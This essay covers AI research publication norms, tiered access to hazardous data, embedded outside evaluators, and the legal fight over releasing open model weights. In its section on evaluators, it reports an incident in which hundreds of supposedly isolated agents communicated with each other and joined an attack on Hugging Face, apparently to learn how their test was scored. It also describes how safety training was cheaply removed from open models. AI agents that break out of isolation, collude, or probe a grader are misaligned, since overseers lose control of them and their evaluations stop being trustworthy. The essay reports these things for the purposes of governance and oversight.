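Scientists argued about missing code before anyone cited catastrophic risk as a reason to withhold it. In January 2020, Google researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Nature* of a model that looked for breast cancer in X-ray images. That October, the journal published an objection from Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a cancer researcher in Toronto, and colleagues. They argued that other scientists could not properly check or build on the work without the code and a fuller description of the training.

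The Google team supplied more detail about its methods but withheld the full code, saying that much of it depended on the company's internal systems and would be of little use elsewhere. The team also warned that people might misuse a medical tool released without regulatory approval. That is a safety reason of a sort, but it concerns patients and an unapproved product rather than hostile governments or uncontrollable AI.

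Medical AI studies are often published without the data or materials needed to reproduce them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* found that only two of nine studies shared both. Sharing data doesn't always make a study reproducible. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to reproduce 28 studies that used the same hospital database to predict deaths. In more than half, the new sample differed in size from the reported one by over 25%, because the original researchers hadn't explained clearly which patients they had included. Poor documentation and commercial interest can lead to the same complaints as safety restrictions, so reviewers shouldn't assume that missing material was withheld because it was dangerous.

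### Harm as a reviewing question

Reviewers traditionally asked whether a paper was correct and interesting. In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, including possible harms. This section did not count towards the page limit.

The organisers sent mixed messages about what could get a paper rejected. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out that the conference's FAQ said no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement, while the call for papers said the conference might reject work for ethical reasons. These could both be true, since the quality of a statement is separate from the ethics of the research, but authors could easily be confused about how candid to be.

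Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Zhang and colleagues count this as a form of pre-publication review, which most of their respondents had supported a year earlier.

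The four rejections are a documented but tiny effect on acceptance at a conference that accepted about 1,900 papers. Nothing in the published account connects the rejected papers with catastrophic misuse or faster AI progress, so they aren't evidence that NeurIPS was suppressing dangerous AI methods. The conditions on the other seven papers suggest that the advisers were often concerned about data.

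The separate section lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts that the 2021 organisers, after a survey of authors and a workshop, replaced it with a checklist in which harmful effects were one item among several. The idea had meanwhile spread to CVPR, a large computer vision conference, which "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

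By 2025 ICML required an impact statement, but it offered a standard sentence for authors with nothing particular to report. The NeurIPS checklist that year included a question about what safeguards would accompany the release of models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors could still answer "no" on releasing code, unless the code was central to the paper's contribution. An author can satisfy most of these requirements with a few sentences.

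ACL's procedure relies more on specialists. Its reviewers can send a paper to ethics reviewers, who look mainly at data collection, possible misuse of the work, and disadvantages for minority groups. At the 2023 conference, the ethics committee could recommend rejection. Under ACL Rolling Review, an ethical concern leads to an ethics review and is not grounds for rejection without one.

None of these procedures can keep a method secret once its authors have put it online, and since January 2024 ACL Rolling Review has let authors post papers under their own names before review. The possibility of rejection may still make authors more careful, but conference ethics review is better suited to protecting research subjects and setting expectations than to stopping dangerous information from spreading.

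### Papers that hold back data or prompts

Authors sometimes have a good reason to withhold part of their evidence. Zhang and colleagues withheld the individual responses to their survey because they had promised respondents privacy, and in such a small profession a reader might recognise someone from their answers. They published detailed breakdowns by group instead, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted the paper. Readers can check whether the conclusions follow from the breakdowns, but not whether the researchers calculated the breakdowns correctly.

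ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to consider whether authors will release their code and data, whether they give a sufficient reason if they won't, and whether reviewers can at least see the material. The policy doesn't mention information hazards, but an author could use it to argue for withholding a set of dangerous prompts. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential and may not put them into outside AI services that could retain them.

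Letting reviewers see withheld material works when it is only moderately sensitive. A reviewer can read a sample of the withheld prompts, check whether they test what the paper claims, and ask how the authors scored the answers. But sending a workable plan for a biological weapon to volunteers who haven't been vetted to handle it would be reckless. A conference would need a few trusted specialists to review such material, and everyone else would have to rely on their verdict.

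How much outsiders can verify also depends on whether the model's weights are public. OpenAI kept its deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss private, but a well-funded laboratory could repeat the training on the public weights and see whether it got similar results. Outsiders who wanted to check ARC Evals' report on GPT-4 and Claude had neither the transcripts nor the weights.

If researchers immediately publish prompts that expose a flaw in a closed model, other people can exploit it. If they wait for the company to fix the flaw, the prompts may no longer work, and a failed replication could mean either that the fix succeeded or that the paper was wrong. Researchers can reduce this doubt by recording the model version and test date and letting a reviewer run the test before the fix. The company could also keep the old version available to a few outside researchers. With an open-weight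 model, anyone can repeat the test years later, but they can also keep exploiting the flaw.

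## Joint projects and partial disclosure

Researchers who don't want to publish everything can still share part of their work, or share it with only some people. There are four common ways to do this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | Colleagues or a committee assess possible harms before release | Google's review of research for potential abuse | The reviewers usually work for the organisation whose research they judge |
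| Staged release | The developer publishes stronger versions one at a time and watches for misuse | GPT-2 | Nobody can recall the earlier versions |
| Structured access | People use a model through a service that the developer can monitor and cut off | GPT-3's API | Users can't inspect the model and depend on the developer's permission |
| Sharing with vetted researchers | Approved people receive the sensitive material itself | The four institutions that studied larger versions of GPT-2 | Somebody has to judge the applicants, and recipients may leak |

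Developers can combine these arrangements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for biological work. Applicants must tell the company about themselves and their plans, but even approved applicants don't receive the weights.

### Proposals for publication rules

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. The 26 contributors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. They suggested assessing risks before publication in sensitive areas such as hacking, offering models through a central service, and sharing some results only with organisations that could keep them safe. They presented these as ideas to investigate,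 and doubted that restricting code would be enough, because a determined attacker could steal it. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition.

Whittlestone and Ovadya divided each release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They also asked who should decide and who should pay for the process, and thought that established institutions could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as a pretext for secrecy. The law professor Rebecca Crootof suggested a simpler check in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She argued that a developer can withhold a system and still disclose what it can do and why it is being withheld, so that outsiders can criticise an implausible reason. This works only if the developer provides enough evidence to judge the reason, and OpenAI provided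 little when it withheld GPT-4's methods.

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and debated whether to publish an invention that criminals could misuse. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a survey of 20 researchers conducted afterwards. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was tiny and unscientific, though respondents disagreed in similar ways in the much larger survey by Zhang and colleagues later that year.

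The Partnership on AI later published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It also described problems that arise when each group makes its own rules. A team might withhold its training data for safety, and a conference that requires data sharing might then reject its paper. A company might delay a release to prepare safeguards while a competitor launches a similar product without them.

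A researcher who waits to publish may also lose credit for a discovery. One remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper. Nobody can recover the paper from the hash, but once the author releases the paper, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke did something similar by publishing his law of springs as an anagram.

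*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, developed this into a proposal for AI laboratories. Researchers would store a dangerous finding in an encrypted, time-stamped repository, with a statement of why they had not published it. They would release it once another team published much the same thing or, if they chose, after a set period. This would protect their claim to priority, but the two teams would probably still split the citations, and somebody would have to decide when two findings were similar enough to trigger release. It could also delay results that other safety researchers need.

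Wasil and colleagues also proposed Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, made up of a laboratory's own safety and security staff. Before a major release, researchers would complete a questionnaire about its dangers, its effect on competition and the alternatives to full disclosure. The board could approve harmless papers after reading only the abstract, and would answer within perhaps two weeks. But its members might hesitate to oppose a release their bosses wanted. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to review projects and papers, but Wasil and colleagues wanted a board specifically for long-term catastrophic risks.

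Companies adopted the proposals they could carry out alone. Staged release and hosted access became common, and hosted access also earned money. Several laboratories set up internal review, and NeurIPS asked authors to discuss harms. But the field never agreed on the shared rules the dinner guests wanted, and outsiders rarely have a say in a company's review. Google DeepMind's decision to delay strategic papers shows how review can come to protect a commercial lead, as Brundage and colleagues had feared.

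### The Paraphrase Project

In October 2025 *Science* published a study but required readers to apply for access to its most sensitive data. The study was about the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders to avoid making a dangerous toxin or part of a virus for the wrong customer. Two years earlier Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the checking software missed them. They called their work the Paraphrase Project.

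The researchers told manufacturers and US officials privately. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says a larger group then spent ten months working discreetly on a fix and distributed it to manufacturers around the world. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had an initial fix within two weeks. Writing and expanding the paper took about two months, but deciding what to publish took at least another year and a half.

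The team could follow computer security's disclosure custom because it knew whom to warn. More than 40 DNA companies and related organisations belong to one consortium and could update their software. The Partnership on AI had pointed out that a researcher who finds a way to fake realistic video has nobody obvious to notify. The project is therefore a good model for AI research that exposes a flaw somebody can fix, but a poorer one for research that makes deception easier.

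Some experts told the team that nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered disease could be catastrophic, while others said defences were impossible without it. The team submitted a paper without the most sensitive details. *Science* rejected it because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent attackers from replicating the work.

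The team then considered whether publishing each piece of information would change the risk, and restored much of what it had left out of its December 2024 preprint. It gave the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that holds it in three tiers. One contains the redesigned sequences, another adds the results of screening them, and the last contains the code.

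A committee decides who receives the material. Applicants need a reason for wanting it and a connection with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said most people with a legitimate purpose should be able to get access. The committee gives applicants it refuses a list of reasons, and they can reply. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. It also says the company knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard.

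Ordinary readers can check the general method and the overall results. Approved researchers can also examine individual sequences or run the code, depending on their access tier. But even they can't confirm from these files that a redesigned toxin would work, because the study relied on computer simulations.

The scheme has ties to the people whose work it holds. Alexanian is a co-author of the paper, and Microsoft, where Horvitz and Wittmann work, paid for the endowment. These ties are no reason to doubt the findings, particularly since Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, notes that the study involved four commercial DNA companies. But someone who suspected an error in the paper would want people without those ties to decide who could look for it.

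Approved recipients may also leak, and as Conjecture calculated, the risk grows quickly with their number. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, if 500 people each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. A scheme that admits most legitimate researchers should therefore hold only material whose eventual leak would be tolerable. The three tiers seem to meet this test, since the team withheld them because they would make an attacker's work somewhat easier and did not consider them a complete recipe.

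Others may copy the arrangement. IBBIS was already discussing similar schemes with other holders of sensitive data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes controlling access to the tools themselves. Most academic groups, however, can't afford to endow a gatekeeper, and universities give little credit for running one.

### What outsiders need in order to test a model

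*Science* could insist on more detail because the Paraphrase team wanted to publish there. Academics who want to study a company's closed model have much less bargaining power. They need permission to test it, enough access to find serious faults, and the right to publish their results.

Outsiders usually have black-box access, meaning they can send a model text and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this is too little for a thorough inspection. A tester may never try the rare input that triggers a dangerous response, and an answer reveals little about what caused it. With access to the weights, testers can search for such inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal calculations, and train it further to reveal abilities it normally doesn't show. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss supports the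 argument, since the company had to retrain the model to estimate what an attacker could do with it.

Casper and colleagues also wanted inspectors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Companies fear losing their secrets, but they could run an inspector's analysis on their own computers without handing over a model's weights, or let inspectors work on site.

Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so independent testers who look for weaknesses could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Such research is hard to distinguish from a real attack until the researcher reports it.

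In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith. In return, researchers would follow rules on avoiding harm and disclosing faults. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that many speakers at a workshop supported such protections, and noted that software security already had legal protections and paid rewards for reporting flaws. A safe harbour would be a modest but useful reform. It wouldn't give anyone deeper access, and a company's promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or other people whose data a test exposes.

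A researcher who gets deeper access usually has to accept confidentiality. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have fair reasons to protect customer data and trade secrets, but the same information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous. Academics build their careers on publications, so a project the company can suppress is risky for a doctoral student. Safety organisations can impose similar obstacles, and MIRI expected to lose help from outside researchers because of its secrecy.

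### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, companies have made their most visible concessions to a few organisations they selected rather than to independent testers in general. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why those organisations wanted more than a finished model to test, because nobody could have learned what happened, or why, by questioning a chatbot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the following month, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their test's scoring program worked.

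In September Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work or barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Barring them would be a serious restriction because so few organisations can do the job. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

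Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms, which Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and most of what its own risk team can see | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
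| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

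METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what Casper and colleagues wanted, although the models' architecture, customer data and legally privileged documents remain off limits. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. That comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank inspectors have legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them.

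OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but pointed out that they are short, restrict whom evaluators can talk to, and exclude the company's internal messaging system. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's project covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

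Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them blamed their dismissals on their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the company had good grounds, other employees may now think it safer to tell evaluators as little as possible.

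Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it as examples. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators then need funding from donors or governments. The companies still choose which evaluators to admit, and so far they have named specialist organisations instead of universities.

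### Safety research that needs open weights

Academics can download an open-weight model without a company's invitation or a contract, and nobody can veto their findings. Without such models, some safety research would hardly be possible, including most interpretability research and tests of whether safeguards survive further training.

Even the case against open weights relies on research done with open weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want developers to stop publishing the weights of the most capable models, partly because anyone can remove the safeguards. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Meta had released the weights, so the researchers could demonstrate the problem without asking its permission. Another team removed safeguards with about 100 training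 examples. A different group did something similar to a closed model through a service that lets customers train it further, but the provider of such a service can detect the attempt and withdraw access.

It is hard to say how much safety research would suffer under a restriction. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles found more than 250 publications that needed open weights, but they counted research of every kind. A ban on new releases would leave existing models in circulation, so academics could keep studying them. The damage would grow as companies built models with new abilities and ways of failing, because findings about old models might no longer apply. But some research on protecting open models would become less urgent if developers released fewer of them.

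Toh and Jain propose keeping weights available for less capable models and giving vetted organisations recorded access to the strongest. They want independent bodies to set the access tiers, so that a developer could not exclude its critics. Structured access could then replace much of what academics would lose without the strongest models' weights, if it let them examine and retrain a model and publish without the company's approval. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows that a company can offer some of this, but it covers six people.

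## Academics and the fight over legal limits on model release

The access tiers that Toh and Jain propose would need the force of law, because a developer that rejects them can publish its weights anyway. Voluntary rules had already shown this weakness in 2023. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but somebody leaked them a week after the announcement, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* recounts. Meta at first tried to remove the copies, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Other laboratories couldn't stop Meta by keeping their own models closed, and some people who thought open weights were dangerous wanted governments to intervene.

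### A case for limits and a statement for openness

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed case for legal limits on model release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Many of the 22 contributors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and others worked at universities including Cambridge, Harvard and Montreal.

They expected future models to help people make biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure, though they thought existing models were not yet capable enough. Openness usually makes ordinary software easier to defend, but they expected it to favour attackers as models improved, partly because users can undo a model's safeguards and ignore later corrections. They also argued that developers could provide some of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as staged release and structured access.

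Earlier proposals had mostly asked researchers and companies to restrain themselves. Seger and colleagues doubted that all developers would, and suggested that governments enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines. They accepted that a model too risky to publish might become safe to publish later, as defences improved. Their argument is weakest on the alternatives to open weights, because researchers get structured access only if a company agrees, and companies have given very few outsiders deep access.

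At the end of October 2023, as governments prepared for an AI safety summit in Britain, opponents of restriction published Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison," and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

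The academics who signed included Deborah Raji of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped release the copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Two researchers from Mila, the Montreal institute where Yoshua Bengio was scientific director, also signed. Other signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau worked for Meta, and three people came from Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights.

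The statement is less opposed to limits than its slogan suggests. Its signatories said they held different views on how to release open models, and they did not say what a developer should do with a model that could help someone build a weapon. They called it naive to think that "tight and proprietary control" was the only path to safety, but Seger and colleagues had also wanted outside researchers to examine closed models.

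Some academics object to limits mainly on economic grounds. Thirty of them, mostly economists, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which urges governments to promote open models because they help new companies compete. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two studies that found open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Daniel Björkegren, who wrote that paper, and Frank Nagle, who co-wrote one of the studies, both signed the statement. The signatories compared fears about open models to early fears about encryption, which they thought had proved minor compared with the benefits, but acknowledged a "vigorous debate" over misuse. The price difference is a good reason to consider the economic cost of a restriction, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm the restriction would prevent.

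### A US agency asks for more evidence

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required the government to consult the public about open weights. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president. In a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models.

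On 30 July 2024, the agency published a report that supported making the main components of powerful models widely available and recommended monitoring them without mandating restrictions (NTIA, 2024). According to FedScoop, the report found too little evidence to determine that restrictions "are warranted, or that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". The agency wanted the government to measure how far open models trailed closed ones and develop benchmarks for deciding when to act. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists restrictions on access among the possible later actions.

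The evidence was inconclusive, and NTIA chose to leave models open. An agency that required developers to show their models were safe could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In the latest *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may commit themselves to ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

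Collecting evidence may not resolve the dilemma, and a government that waits for a precise estimate of marginal risks and benefits may never act. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the NTIA's view that measuring them would be "extremely difficult" even if somebody could predict a model's performance perfectly.

### What California's SB 1047 required

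By then, California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047, which could have stopped some model releases. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February 2024. Its official backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a safety nonprofit.

The final text, in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It gave the developer duties at several stages:

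1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. It could black out trade secrets and details that might endanger the public.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
3. It could not release a model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling such a harm.
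4. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was a simple test of marginal risk, measured against other public sources.

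The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. An employee punished for reporting a danger could ask a court for a temporary order against the company.

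Earlier drafts of the bill had gone further. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that supports open development, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill also covered models of "similar performance", judged by undefined benchmarks, so a cheap but capable model might have qualified. The group also understood the shutdown duty to include every altered version of a model, which no developer could carry out after publishing the weights. The final text defined covered models only by computing and cost, and narrowed the shutdown duty. But AI Alliance members later said their concerns remained, including undue burdens on open-source development.

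### Testing the academics' objections

The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher. On 6 August, Li (2024) argued in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, "shackle" open-source development and cripple academic research.

Li's objection to the shutdown duty was mistaken. She wrote that every model above a certain size would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only models and altered copies "controlled by a developer", so the duty would not have applied to a copy on a university's computers. Bengio (2024) explained in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a reply published on 15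 August, that this exception existed to let open-source developers comply. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no new version of the bill between 3 July and 19 August, so the exception was almost certainly already in the bill when Li wrote. Marcus made the same correction in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

A separate clause required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the models of customers using enough computing to train a covered model. Few academics could afford that much computing.

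Li had a better case on liability for altered models, though she exaggerated when she suggested that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their work. The bill applied only to very expensive models and required reasonable care, not perfect foresight. But the original developer could remain responsible for an altered model unless whoever altered it spent over $10 million on at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training. Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200.

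Below that threshold, however, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause a critical harm. The clause defining these copies is clumsy and could be read as excluding cheap alterations, but the bill also required developers to test for the removal of safeguards. A company can't prevent dangerous changes once it has published the weights, so withholding a sufficiently dangerous model might be the only way to comply. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers can't track what others change, and that compliance would still be a significant burden after the amendments.

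Bengio did not deny this. He wrote that compliance would be more than "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He argued that society should weigh the risks and benefits of such models democratically instead of leaving the decision to the most reckless company. He and Li therefore disagreed more about whether the bill was desirable than about what it would do.

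The bill threatened universities mostly indirectly. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but warned that this could change if public investment grew. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organisations might train models large enough for the bill to cover. Both were right in principle, because the bill's definition of a developer had no exception for universities. In practice, academics had more to lose as users of models, because they depend on weights that companies choose to publish.

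Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. It did, but California was already dealing with those in other laws.

### Supporters, opponents and their interests

Bengio was one of several senior academics who supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, dated 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it did not create a licensing system. The other signatories were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School. The bill's sponsors counted over 70 academic researchers among its supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

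Faculty at the same universities disagreed about the bill. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reports that Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, opposed it alongside Li. Andrew Ng, who had taught machine learning at Stanford and ran the investment firm AI Fund, also opposed it.

Companies had other objections: the cost of compliance, the risk of lawsuits, and the possibility that start-ups would leave the state. OpenAI opposed the bill, but at the time it had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, so the effect on open models can hardly have been its main concern. Some employees disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes a letter supporting the bill from people at leading AI companies, who thought their firms could feasibly test for severe harms.

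Several academics had interests of their own. Lovely noted in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Fortune did not mention this when it published her essay. Stoica had co-founded the software company Databricks, which publishes open models. On the other side, Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm backed the bill, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of Seger's colleagues worked. These ties may explain why some arguments received so much attention, but the text of the bill is a better test of whether those arguments were right.

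Li's essay was influential despite its mistake about the kill switch. Eight members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune reports that they and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with Li.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but mostly for other reasons. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open-source software or universities' access to models. Newsom argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Li, by contrast, had feared that the bill would eventually cover too many models. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

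### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how to regulate advanced AI. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act had already set rules for general-purpose models.

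| Law | Which models | Treatment of open weights | Treatment of universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Same limits on release, but no duty to shut down other people's copies | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Exempts models made only for research |
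| SB 53, since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Same duties as for closed models | No exemption |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 after amendments | Same duties as for closed models | The bill passed in 2025 exempted academic research |

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing some technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which the weights alone would not reveal. The exemption does not cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", whose developers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

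A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code takes into account that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and encourages them to focus on adding safeguards beforehand and warning users about risks. This makes it easier to comply, but users can still remove the safeguards.

The EU law also exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a university can experiment on a model privately without following these rules. But if it publishes the weights for any company to use, it may struggle to argue that research is still the sole purpose.

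SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information but, unlike SB 1047, does not forbid the release of models that are too dangerous. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model. Deploying includes making a model available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so it clearly covers publishing weights. The law has no exemption for universities, and one as rich as Stanford would exceed its $500 million revenue threshold. Universities are unaffected mainly because none of them trains models large enough to be covered.

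The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not count colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were "engaging in academic research". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with an agreement to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

None of these laws bans open weights outright. The EU rules come closest to limiting them, because a developer that can't reduce a systemic risk enough may have to keep the weights private. Academics' worst fear about SB 1047 was that it would force companies to stop publishing, and no American state law has done that.

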